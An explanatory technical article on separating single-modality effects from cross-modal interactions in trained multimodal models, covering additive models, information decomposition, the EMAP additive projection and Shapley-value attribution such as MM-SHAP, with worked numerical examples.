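# Separating single-modality effects from cross-modal interactions in trained multimodal models: additive projection and Shapley attribution

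## What it means for a model to combine its inputs

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes more than one kind of input, or *modality*, such as an image and a question in visual question answering, or words and tone of voice in sentiment analysis. People build such models because they expect the modalities to be more useful together than separately, but high accuracy does not confirm this. A model can achieve high accuracy by scoring the image and the text separately and adding the scores, in which case the text never changes the image's contribution to the total.

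Several *post-hoc* methods test whether a trained model combines its inputs. They run the model on chosen inputs and record its outputs, without changing its weights. The outputs are usually *logits*, the raw scores a classifier gives each class before they are converted to probabilities.

A model's architecture alone rarely shows whether the model uses cross-modal interactions. In *late fusion*, separate models each score one modality and a last step pools the scores. If that step sums them, the model can only add the modalities' separate effects. In *early fusion*, one network processes the modalities jointly, so one input can alter the effect of another. But as Hessel and Lee (2020) point out in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, such a network does not necessarily learn these interactions, particularly where simpler patterns suffice.

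### Additive and interactive models

Write t for a text, v for an image and f(t,v) for the logit that a model gives some class. The model is *additive* if its output splits into a function of the text plus a function of the image:

f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

Either function can be arbitrarily complex; f_T could be a large language model. But an image must contribute the same amount to the score whatever sentence accompanies it. The simplest example is a linear model over concatenated text and image features. Every model that does not split this way is *interactive*. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for visualizing multimodal models, adopts the same criterion from older statistical work, where a function contains an interaction if and only if it cannot be written as a sum of single-modality functions.

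Two small tables show the difference. Let each input be 0 or 1. In this one the text adds 2 and the image adds 1:

| Additive | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t = 1 | 2 | 3 |

Moving from the left column to the right adds 1 in both rows. Now take exclusive or (XOR), whose output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1:

| XOR | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t = 1 | 1 | 0 |

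Here the same change of image raises the output by 1 in the top row and lowers it by 1 in the bottom row, which no additive function can do. In an additive table the two diagonals must have equal sums, because f(0,0) + f(1,1) and f(0,1) + f(1,0) each contain all four single-input terms once. The XOR diagonals sum to 0 and 2.

*Cross-modal interaction* is what remains after subtracting the additive part:

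I(t,v) = f(t,v) − f_T(t) − f_V(v)

A table that is not additive has no single obvious additive part. Subtracting t + v from XOR leaves −2 in the bottom-right cell and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the constant ½ instead leaves −½ where the inputs agree and ½ where they differ. The empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP) defines the additive part as the additive predictions closest to the model's outputs in squared error, while Shapley values average the effect of adding each input over all possible orders.

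Whether a function counts as additive also depends on whether one looks at the score or the decision. Two binary inputs allow sixteen yes-or-no functions, and Hessel and Lee count fourteen whose decisions an additive model can fit, all but XOR and its negation. Only six of the sixteen are additive as exact 0-or-1 outputs. For example, "and", which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, fails the diagonal test as a table of exact outputs, but the additive score t + v with a threshold of 1.5 makes every decision correctly. Interaction can be needed far more often when each modality has more features. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical circuits with three binary features in each modality and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

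### Gains without interaction

Two modalities are complementary when each carries evidence that the other lacks. Complementary evidence can raise accuracy in a purely additive way, and in one standard case addition is the best that any model could do. Suppose that, among examples with the same label y, text and image vary independently. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds of y given t and v = log prior odds + log [P(t|y=1) / P(t|y=0)] + log [P(v|y=1) / P(v|y=0)]

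For a two-class problem, the left side is the ideal logit, and the right side is a constant plus a text term plus an image term. If the prior odds are even, the text of a post favours "popular" by 3 to 1 and its image favours "not popular" by 5 to 1, then the combined odds of "popular" are 3 to 5. Adding the image changes the prediction, but there is still no interaction, because this image would subtract log 5 from the logit of any post. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable health sensors, similarly distinguishes independent noisy readings of one cause, which justify combining sensors, from information that exists only in their joint configuration.

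It is easy to find real tasks on which an additive model of two inputs outperforms models of either one alone. On a task of predicting which of two Reddit posts proved more popular, Hessel and Lee trained linear models that reached 59.1% accuracy from images, 61.1% from text and 63.7% from both. On a four-way task about how literally a tweet's picture and words overlap, the F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) were 47.2 from images, 37.6 from text and 51.3 from both. The combined models are additive by construction, so their higher scores cannot come from interactions between image and text. Outperforming image-only and text-only models therefore shows that a model uses both inputs, but not that it combines them.

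### Information in the data

Statements such as "the caption and the picture contain the same information" describe a dataset, and their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a model on it. Information theory makes them precise. The mutual information between an input X and a label Y, MI(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources provide about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. If one source is a copy of the target and the other is a constant, the information is *unique* to the first. If both are copies, it is *redundant*. If the sources are independent fair bits and the target is their XOR, the information is *synergistic*, because the two sources together determine the target but neither provides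 any information about it alone.

Sarcasm is the standard example of synergy outside logic gates. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* that detecting it depends on the conflict between the literal words and the speaker's voice or face. *BioSync* builds a synthetic example of synergy in which the class is the sign of a heart-rate signal multiplied by a brain-wave signal, which is in effect XOR for continuous quantities.

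With R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for unique information and S for synergy, *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets out the accounts as follows:

MI(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

MI(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

MI(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

These are three equations in four unknowns, so one of the parts has to be defined independently, and the proposed definitions disagree. For "and" with two fair, independent inputs, the pair carries 0.811 bits about the output and each input alone carries 0.311. The definition used in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. It is still unsettled whether two independent inputs can share information about an output. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) allows this because the gate itself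 creates the overlap. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) does not, so it assigns 0.311 bits of unique information to each input and leaves 0.189 for synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) measures how much a signal could disclose about the output while disclosing nothing about either input by itself. For "and", such a signal can report only whether the inputs agree, which provides 0.311 bits about the output.

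None of these quantities refers to a model, so the data can have synergy when the model has no interaction, or the reverse. An additive score with a threshold solves "and", although all of these definitions find synergy there. A linear model trained on XOR data also contains no interaction, and it fails. For the reverse case, suppose text t and image v are both exact copies of a binary label, which makes the data wholly redundant. One model might compute the average of t and v, and another their product. The two models agree on every pair in the data, because both inputs are 0 or both are 1, but the product is an interactive function. They differ only on mismatched pairs, which never occur in the data. The dataset alone therefore does not determine a model's structure.

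### Why the usual checks leave the question open

Researchers noticed early that models could answer questions about images nearly as well without seeing the image. On DAQUAR, an early dataset of such questions, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported 17.15% accuracy for a version of its model that never received the image and 19.43% for the best version that did. People guessing without the image scored 7.86%.

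In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) report that their network scored 58.5% without the image on Visual7W, a test with four answer choices per question. That beat the attention-based model published with the dataset (55.6%), but fell short of the best earlier system (62.2%) and of their own network with the image (67.1%). A version given only the candidate answers still reached 52.9%. Hessel and Lee cite this paper when they recall that a method that ignored the image entirely "broke" an early visual question-answering challenge, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

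Dataset builders responded by rebalancing their data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired each question with two similar images that have different answers. Rebalancing has only partly fixed the problem. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five current models the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images and discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 items as answerable from text. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Some newer tests are harder to answer from text alone. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models score only about 1 to 9% without the image.

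The text-only baseline that Jabri and colleagues trained is a separate model from the full network, with its own weights. Its 58.5% accuracy measures how well the correct answer can be predicted from the question and answer text alone. It doesn't show how the full network reaches 67.1%, because that network may use the image even where the text would have been enough.

Removing the image from the same trained model avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't establish whether the model's score depends on interactions between image and text. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that without the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, falls from 62.1% to 26.6% on the MMStar benchmark, where chance is 25%. The model clearly depends on the image there, but an additive model that drew most of its score from the image would fall too.

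Madaan and colleagues go further by replacing the image or the question with one from another example, so that the model still receives a natural input of each kind. Only four of 23 benchmarks showed dependence on the two inputs jointly and on neither alone, the pattern that XOR would produce. On most of the others, models beat chance using a single modality, and in those cases the scores cannot distinguish interaction from an additive gain like the one on the Reddit task. They note that their results reflect the model as well as the data, which is why they take a majority vote over three models.

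The remaining practice is to compare a simple model with a more expressive one and attribute the difference to interaction. Hessel and Lee object that such differences are often small, and that the hyperparameter search (the tuning of training settings), the random seed or the number of models tried can produce them. Even a reliable gain doesn't establish that the model combines text and images. On one Twitter sentiment task, their linear model scored 76.1% and a support vector machine able to multiply features scored 80.9%. The support vector machine can multiply text features by image features, but it can also multiply text features by one another, so the gain could come from a better f_T, which depends on text alone.

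### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from using one measurement to answer several questions. One question is what function f the model computes, including its outputs on pairs that no dataset contains. Decomposing those outputs can address this question without labels.

Testing whether a model's interactions improve its accuracy requires labels. A model may have large interaction terms that never change which class scores highest, or that change it for the worse as often as for the better. The test is to remove the interactions, keep everything else and measure accuracy again.

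Analyzing a fixed model cannot show what another model could learn from the data, because the fixed model may have missed a pattern that a larger training set or a different architecture would have caught. Hessel and Lee acknowledge that, on real datasets, their own method reveals no more about the reasoning a task requires than model comparison does. That evidence has to come from retraining models with and without the capacity for cross-modal interactions, or from estimates of the information in the data.

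## Theory: the closest additive approximation to a trained model

Statisticians define the additive part of a function using the *functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance), which splits a function of several inputs into a constant, a term for each input and terms for combinations of inputs. Hooker (2004), in *Discovering additive structure in black box functions*, used it to measure how close a trained model is to a sum of simpler functions. Hessel and Lee adapted his method to image-text classifiers and called the result EMAP.

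### Functional ANOVA

For a text t and an image v, the decomposition is

f(t,v) = μ + g_T(t) + g_V(v) + I(t,v)

where μ is a constant. Without further conditions this equation permits absurd answers. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives an example in which one of the single-input terms includes the number of shoes you own. The sum still equals the model's output, because the interaction term absorbs whatever the other terms get wrong.

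Functional ANOVA rules this out by requiring every term except the constant to average zero over each input it depends on. The interaction term I(t,v) must therefore average zero over the images for any given text, and over the texts for any given image. If the interaction terms for some text averaged 2, that 2 would depend only on the text, so it would have to go into g_T instead. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022) show in *DIME*, a method for explaining multimodal models, that only one interaction term satisfies the condition for a given model.

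Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out a surprising result of this condition: "and" and "or" contain the same kind of interaction as XOR. If the four input combinations are equally common, the interaction term of "and" is ¼ where the inputs agree and −¼ where they differ. The term for "or" has the opposite signs, and the term for XOR is twice that of "or". "Or" is therefore a sum of single-input terms plus half of XOR, and "and" is the same sum minus half of XOR. Interaction accounts for a third of the variance of "and" and "or", and all of the variance of XOR.

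The split also depends on the data. Take a model that multiplies a text feature x by an image feature z, and write a and b for the averages of x and z:

xz = ab + b(x − a) + a(z − b) + (x − a)(z − b)

If the features vary independently, only the last term is interaction. Suppose both features have a variance of 1. When both averages are 0, the middle terms vanish and interaction accounts for all of the output's variance. When both averages are 3, interaction accounts for only 1/19 of it, about 5%, although the model still computes the same product. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states the general rule that a product is a pure interaction only if its factors are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that interaction effects can only be understood together with a data distribution. In their experiments on tabular data, changing the estimate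 of that distribution sometimes changed the effects dramatically.

### Partial dependence

To find a text's own contribution, one averages the model's output for that text over many images. Statisticians call this average the *partial dependence* of f on t:

f_T(t) = average of f(t,v) over v

For each text, Hessel and Lee follow Hooker and the statistician Jerome Friedman in averaging over all images, not only the ones that accompany that text in the data. Suppose a model ignores its text and outputs v, and t and v are always equal in the data. Averaging only over the images that accompany text t would give t, which wrongly attributes an effect to the text. The average over all images is the same for every text, which is correct for a model that ignores text.

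This choice also keeps the mathematics simple. When every text is paired with every image equally often, text and image are independent, even if they are strongly correlated in the original data. For independent inputs, the functional ANOVA has an explicit formula. For dependent inputs, *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) notes that the standard construction no longer gives orthogonal (mutually uncorrelated) terms, so their variances don't add up to the total variance. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues still describe the dependent case as challenging to estimate from data. The drawback of independence is that the model must score mismatched pairs, many of them unlike anything in its training data.

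### The EMAP algorithm

EMAP starts from a trained model and N text-image pairs, usually the evaluation set.

1. Run the model on every text with every image. This gives an N × N table of logits, f_ij = f(t_i,v_j), with the true pairs on its diagonal.
2. Compute the mean of each row, the mean of each column and the grand mean of the whole table.
3. For each true pair, predict its row mean plus its column mean minus the grand mean.

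The row mean is the text's average score across all images, and the column mean is the image's average score across all texts. Both include the grand mean, so adding them counts it twice, and step 3 subtracts it once. (One displayed equation in Hessel and Lee's paper has a plus sign before the grand mean, but this is a misprint; their algorithm subtracts it.) The grand mean has to cover all N² cells. The mean over the true pairs alone can differ from it when the texts and images are correlated, and using it would shift every prediction by the same constant.

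The procedure involves no training, has no settings to tune and uses no labels. Labels are needed only afterwards, to compare the accuracy of the EMAP predictions with that of the original model.

The mismatched pairs are necessary because the true pairs alone cannot show whether the model is additive. If every text in the dataset is different, an additive function can reproduce any model's scores on the true pairs exactly, by setting f_T(t_i) to the model's score for pair i and f_V to zero. Checking whether a text's contribution stays the same requires pairing it with a second image. *ORACLE* (2025), a method for explaining neural networks on tabular data, similarly evaluates a trained network over a grid of input values and fits an ANOVA decomposition to the outputs. EMAP's grid consists of whole texts and whole images from the dataset.

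### Why no additive predictions come closer

EMAP's predictions are the additive predictions with the smallest total squared error over all N² cells. Hessel and Lee prove this by treating the text values τ_1, …, τ_N and the image values φ_1, …, φ_N as 2N unknowns and minimizing

L = ½ Σ_i Σ_j (f_ij − τ_i − φ_j)²

The loss L is convex, which means that it has no local minima other than its global ones. To see this, change each τ_i by an amount p_i and each φ_j by q_j. The second-order part of the resulting change in L is ½ Σ_i Σ_j (p_i + q_j)², which is never negative. Any point where all the derivatives are zero is therefore a global minimum. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

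N τ_i + Σ_j φ_j = Σ_j f_ij for every text i

N φ_j + Σ_i τ_i = Σ_i f_ij for every image j

One solution sets τ_i to the mean of row i minus the grand mean, and φ_j to the mean of column j. The first equation holds because N τ_i is the row's sum minus N times the grand mean, and the column means sum to N times the grand mean. The second holds because the τ_i sum to zero.

There are other solutions, but they make the same predictions. Moving from one minimum to another cannot change L, so every p_i + q_j must be zero. That happens only if all the text values rise by some constant c and all the image values fall by c. The overall level therefore cannot be divided uniquely between text and image, but the sum τ_i + φ_j is the same in every solution, and EMAP outputs only that sum.

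The remainder, f_ij minus the EMAP prediction for that cell, is the interaction I of functional ANOVA. Its rows and columns all sum to zero, which makes it uncorrelated over the grid with any function of the text alone or of the image alone. The variance of the table therefore divides exactly:

variance of f = variance due to text + variance due to image + variance due to interaction

Dividing the last term by the left side gives interaction's share of the variance.

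"Closest" means closest over the whole grid, where mismatched cells outnumber true pairs by N − 1 to 1. Other additive approximations can be closer on the true pairs, as in the example with f_V set to zero. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) compares several additive explanations of the same models, including partial dependence, and finds that each distributes interaction differently among the single-feature terms. Additive models trained directly to imitate the black box were generally the most accurate.

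### A worked example

Hessel and Lee illustrate the algorithm with three text-image pairs and a two-class task. A positive logit predicts one class and a negative logit predicts the other. The means are rounded, and the true pairs are in bold.

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | **−1.3** | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| t₂ | 0.8 | **3.0** | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| t₃ | 1.1 | −0.1 | **0.7** | 0.57 |
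| Column mean | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first pair, EMAP predicts −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, and the model gives −1.3. For the second it predicts 2.1 instead of 3.0, and for the third 0.5 instead of 0.7. Adding the grand mean instead of subtracting it would raise every prediction by 1.2 and put the first pair in the wrong class.

Subtracting the EMAP prediction from the logit in all nine cells leaves the interaction terms:

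| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | **−0.50** | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| t₂ | −0.43 | **0.90** | −0.47 |
| t₃ | 0.93 | −1.13 | **0.20** |

The squares of these terms sum to 3.79, and the squared deviations of the nine logits from their grand mean sum to 11.14. Interaction therefore accounts for 34% of the variance, the text for 56%, and the image for 10%.

None of the three true pairs changes class under EMAP. Their order by score also stays the same, so a ranking-based measure would not change either. Of the six mismatched pairs, only t₃ with v₂ changes class, with its score going from −0.1 to 1.03. This does not affect accuracy because that pair has no label.

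### Unchanged accuracy does not mean no interaction

In the worked example, a third of the variance comes from interaction, but removing the interaction does not lower accuracy. This is because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. An interaction term of 0.9 does not change the predicted class when the logit is 3.0.

The discrepancy can be far larger. Take any additive model of three pairs and add these numbers to its logits:

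| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| t₂ | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| t₃ | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Every row and column sums to zero, so the row and column means don't change and EMAP returns the original additive model. On the true pairs, the additive model's predictions match the new model's exactly. If the additive part had a variance of 1, interaction now makes up more than 98% of the variance. All of this interaction is in pairs that the dataset does not contain, so a large share of interaction over the grid doesn't show that the model uses interaction on real examples either. Reporting the interaction terms on the diagonal separately helps show whether it does.

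Accuracy can also stay level because EMAP corrects as many predictions as it spoils. Hessel and Lee check for this by counting how often the model and its EMAP choose the same class. High agreement rules out many such offsetting changes, but it doesn't detect changes in the scores that leave the predicted class the same. In the worked example, the model and its EMAP agree on all the true pairs.

A fall in accuracy after the interactions are removed is more informative, because it shows that the model's accuracy on those examples depended on them. The task itself may still not require interaction. For example, suppose a model computes "and" for two binary inputs, with logits of −1 in the three negative cases and 7 in the positive one, and the four cases are equally common. EMAP gives −3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 5 when both are. The two middle cases change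 sign and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, even though an additive score can classify all four correctly. This happens because EMAP computes the additive predictions closest to the model's logits, and the single large logit shifts them away from the ones that would classify best.

### Computing cost

For N examples, the model has to run N² times, which means 250,000 runs for 500 examples and 100 million for 10,000. When the full evaluation set would take too many runs, Hessel and Lee suggest repeatedly drawing random samples of about 500 examples and applying EMAP to each. For two visual question-answering datasets, they averaged the results of 15 such samples, which takes 3.75 million runs. Networks that encode text and image separately before a joint stage need less computation, because they have to encode each text and each image only once and run only the joint stage on every pairing.

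With sampling, the row mean for a text is an average over the 500 images in the sample, so the same example can receive different EMAP predictions in different samples. Averaging accuracy over many samples reduces the noise in the overall score, but the prediction for any one example still depends on the sample.

### Several output classes

A classifier with d classes produces d logits for each pair, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors for each class. Each unknown appears in only one class's error, so applying the algorithm to each class separately minimizes the total. The predicted class is the one with the highest EMAP logit.

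With more than two classes, interaction terms affect the prediction only through their differences between classes. If an image-text pair raises every class's logit by the same amount, that amount counts as interaction in each class's table but cannot change which class the model predicts.

The table of logits can become large. One of the question-answering datasets has about 3,100 candidate answers, so a sample of 500 examples produces about 775 million logits. Computing the EMAP predictions for the true pairs requires only the logits of those pairs and running totals for the rows and columns.

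### More than two modalities

The formula extends straightforwardly to more modalities, as Hessel and Lee note. For text, image and audio, the approximation is the sum of three means minus twice the grand mean. Each of the three means holds one modality's input fixed and averages the model's output over the other two. With M modalities, one subtracts the grand mean M − 1 times.

Averaging over every combination of 500 texts, 500 images and 500 audio clips takes 125 million model runs. Liang and colleagues warn that approximating such averages may not scale beyond two modalities, which is one reason MULTIVIZ uses second derivatives of the model's output instead.

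With three modalities there is also more than one kind of interaction. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) writes out the functional ANOVA for three factors, in that case three variables in a language model's prompt:

φ(A,B,C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The additive projection keeps the first four terms and discards the other four together. Telling the discarded terms apart requires computing the pairwise terms as well. To get h_AB, one averages the outputs over C and then removes the row and column means from the resulting table, as in the two-modality case. The distinction can matter. Suppose an output is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average over any one input is ½ whatever the other two are, so every pairwise term is zero and h_ABC accounts for all of the variance.

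Treating some of the modalities as one takes less computation. If each image stays with its own audio clip and only the texts are exchanged, the table has N² cells again. It then shows whether text interacts with the image and audio taken jointly, but not whether image and audio interact with each other. The same approach works within a single modality. Hessel and Lee suggest using it to look for interaction between the premise and the hypothesis in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

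### What EMAP says about a single example

EMAP gives every example an additive prediction, and subtracting this from the model's logit leaves an interaction term for that example. Hessel and Lee recommend caution with these per-example comparisons. They use them to find examples where removing the interaction changes the predicted class, because the model's non-additive computation is then large enough to affect its decision. Lyu and colleagues consider this too limited, because most examples don't change class. DIME performs the same subtraction for each example it explains, then uses another method to find the words and image regions behind the additive part and the interaction part. It computes the table of logits once and stores it, so it doesn't have to repeat the N² runs for every explanation.

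The interaction term for a single example is well defined, but it depends on the other examples in the table. In the worked example, the first pair's value of −0.5 means that t₁ and v₁ together score half a point lower than expected from t₁'s average score across all three images and v₁'s average score across all three texts. Removing the third pair and running EMAP on the remaining two-by-two table changes the first pair's interaction term to 0.15 and reduces interaction's share of the variance from 34% to about 1%, even though the model and its logit for that pair stay the same.

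## Theory: Shapley values for tokens and for whole modalities

EMAP runs a model on every pairing of a dataset's texts and images. Shapley values instead come from hiding parts of a single example and recording how the model's output changes. They divide the output among whole modalities or among smaller pieces, such as words and image patches. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953, in *A Value for n-Person Games*, as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

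### Average contributions in a cooperative game

A cooperative game has n players and a *value function*, val(S), which gives the amount that a coalition S of players can earn without the others. Player j's *marginal contribution* to S is the increase in the coalition's earnings when j joins, val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S).

A player's marginal contribution depends on who has already joined. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives an example in which every player owns one glove, a matching pair is worth $1 and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. Suppose one player has a right glove and two have left gloves. The owner of the right glove adds nothing by joining first and $1 by joining second or third.

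Giving each player the amount it adds to the rest of the group doesn't work in general. *The Shapley Value*, course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a game in which the full group of n players earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns 0. Each player adds 1 to the rest of the group, so giving everyone that amount would take n times what the group earns.

Shapley's solution is to average each player's marginal contribution over all n! orders in which the players could join. The owner of the right glove joins first in a third of the orders, and so receives ⅔ of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove receives ⅙. As a formula, the Shapley value of player j is

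φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude j. The weight in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j, since those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after j in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is ⅓ for joining nobody, ⅙ for joining either of the other two alone, and ⅓ for joining both.

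### The axioms

The usual argument for this formula is that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, state in the context of multimodal models:

- *Efficiency*: the players' values sum to val(all) − val(none).
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
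- *Additivity*: if each coalition's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in two other games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in those games.

These conditions allow only one rule. In a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise, players outside the group are dummies and receive nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the k members of the group receive 1/k each. Any game in which the empty coalition has value 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the Shapley values for all of them. The Shapley value therefore splits the weight for the joint presence of k players equally among them.

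Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP. They derive the same formula from a different list of properties. *Local accuracy* corresponds to efficiency, and *missingness* gives zero to any input that the original example lacks. *Consistency* requires that if a model changes so that an input's marginal contributions rise or stay the same in every coalition, the input's value must not fall. (One version of the formula in their paper sums over coalitions that already contain the input but keeps the weight for coalitions that exclude it. With all inputs present, that weight would require the factorial of −1.)

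A SHAP explanation is the sum of a constant and one number per input, so it is additive whether or not the model is. Its additivity is therefore not evidence that the inputs act separately in the model.

### Turning a model into a game

To explain a model's output for one example, we treat its inputs as the players and define the payoff val(S) as the output when only the inputs in S are present. The payoff is usually a single number, such as the logit or probability of one class, and the Shapley values have the same units.

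Most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee describe an early method that trains a separate model on every subset of the inputs, but this requires 2ⁿ models, and the result describes all of them together rather than the one being studied. For a fixed model, they define val(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S. This is hard to compute, so they simplify it. If the inputs are independent, val(S) can be estimated by filling in the absent inputs from other examples and averaging the outputs. For a whole modality, that average is the partial dependence that EMAP uses. If the model is also linear, a single run with average values in place of the absent inputs gives the same result. Neither condition is realistic for an image-text model, but one run per coalition takes little compute, and several methods replace missing inputs with a fixed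 *reference*, such as zeros or a mask token.

The axioms constrain how the Shapley values relate to val, but they don't guarantee that val describes the model well. In the earlier example, the model ignores its text and outputs v, and t and v are always equal. Suppose both are 1 in half the examples and 0 in the rest. When both are 1, the expected output is ½ given neither input and 1 given either or both, so text and image each receive ¼. If absent inputs are instead filled in independently of those present, the text receives 0 and the image ½. The Shapley formula satisfies the dummy axiom in both cases, but the text is a dummy only under independent filling.

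### Estimating the values

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ⁿ coalitions of n inputs. This takes four runs for two whole modalities, but about 1.1 trillion for an example with a total of 40 words and patches.

The simplest approximation adds the inputs to an empty example one at a time, in random order, and records each change in the output. Each order takes n + 1 model runs and gives one marginal contribution per input. Averaging over more orders brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, and inputs whose effects depend strongly on the others need the most orders.

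KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, obtains the values by regression instead. It fits a linear function

g(S) = φ_0 + the sum of φ_j over all j in S

to the values val(S) by weighted least squares. A coalition with k of the M inputs present has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M,k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M,k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four inputs, the weight is ¼ for coalitions of one or three inputs and ⅛ for coalitions of two. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most. For the empty and full coalitions the weight is infinite, which forces the function to match the model's output exactly there. With these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

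Using every coalition takes on the order of 2^M + M³ operations, so for larger M one fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one using ten features and one using only three of 100. Regression gave much more accurate estimates on both.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a family of methods that fit a simple function to a model's outputs on altered inputs. EMAP also fits an additive function by least squares, but over real inputs in new pairings. Its output on a true pair can differ from the model's, and that difference is the interaction. KernelSHAP's function has to match the model's output on the complete example, so any interaction there is included in the values of the individual inputs.

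### A worked example with two modalities

Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the image alone, 0.6 with the text alone and 1.05 with both. There are only two orders in which to add the modalities:

| Order | Added by image | Added by text |
|---|---|---|
| Image first | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Text first | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.625 |

The values sum to 1.05, as efficiency requires. The *main effects*, which are the changes in output when one modality alone is present, are 0.4 and 0.6. They sum to 1.0, so 0.05 is left over. This is the interaction in the game:

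interaction = val(both) − val(image) − val(text) + val(none)

Rearranging the Shapley formula for two players shows where the interaction goes:

φ_image = [val(image) − val(none)] + ½ × interaction

φ_text = [val(text) − val(none)] + ½ × interaction

Each modality receives its main effect plus 0.025, half of the interaction. The regression gives the same result, 0.425 and 0.625, because this is the pair closest to 0.4 and 0.6 that sums to 1.05.

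If the model is additive and the reference is a fixed text t₀ and a fixed image v₀, the interaction is zero and the text's Shapley value is f_T(t) − f_T(t₀). Shapley values therefore describe an additive model correctly, up to the choice of reference. But someone who sees only 0.425 and 0.625 cannot tell whether the model is additive, because an additive model with main effects of 0.425 and 0.625 would have the same Shapley values. Separating main effects from interaction also requires the model's outputs for single modalities. These are computed along the way, but the Shapley values do not include them.

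### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. They compute a value φ_j for every text token (a word or part of a word) and every image patch, ignore the signs and add up the sizes:

Φ_T = sum of |φ_j| over text tokens

Φ_I = sum of |φ_j| over image patches

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

V-SHAP = Φ_I / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

The two shares always total 100%. The paper's printed weight for φ_j has (n − 1)! in the denominator where the standard formula has n!, which makes every value n times too large. The shares are unaffected because the factor n cancels.

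MM-SHAP does not use labels. Earlier measures compared a model's accuracy with and without the image, and Parcalabescu and Frank object that these fail in two situations. If the model's answer is wrong both with and without the image, the difference is zero, although the model may have relied on the image and misread it. The second situation arises in image-sentence alignment, the task of judging whether a caption matches a picture. Given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model answers that they don't match. It will probably give the same answer without the photograph, so the image again appears unimportant. MM-SHAP uses the predicted probability of a match, which can change even when the answer does not. If hiding the word "cat" raises that probability, the word receives a negative value.

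Parcalabescu and Frank hide a text token by replacing it with the model's mask token. They hide an image patch by setting its pixels to zero before the model computes any image features, since the features of one region can contain information about its neighbours. They split images with longer captions into more, smaller patches to keep the numbers of text tokens and patches similar. Most images have 16 patches. Special tokens that gather information from both modalities automatically get a Shapley value of zero.

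For p tokens and patches, they sample 2p + 1 coalitions. An example with a caption of typical length has about 40 tokens and patches, so it needs about 81 model runs, roughly as many as two random orders would need. On one graphics card, this took 2 to 15 seconds per image-caption pair, depending on the model. They used ten times as many coalitions for individual examples shown in detail, but argue that this is unnecessary for dataset averages because the sampling errors average out.

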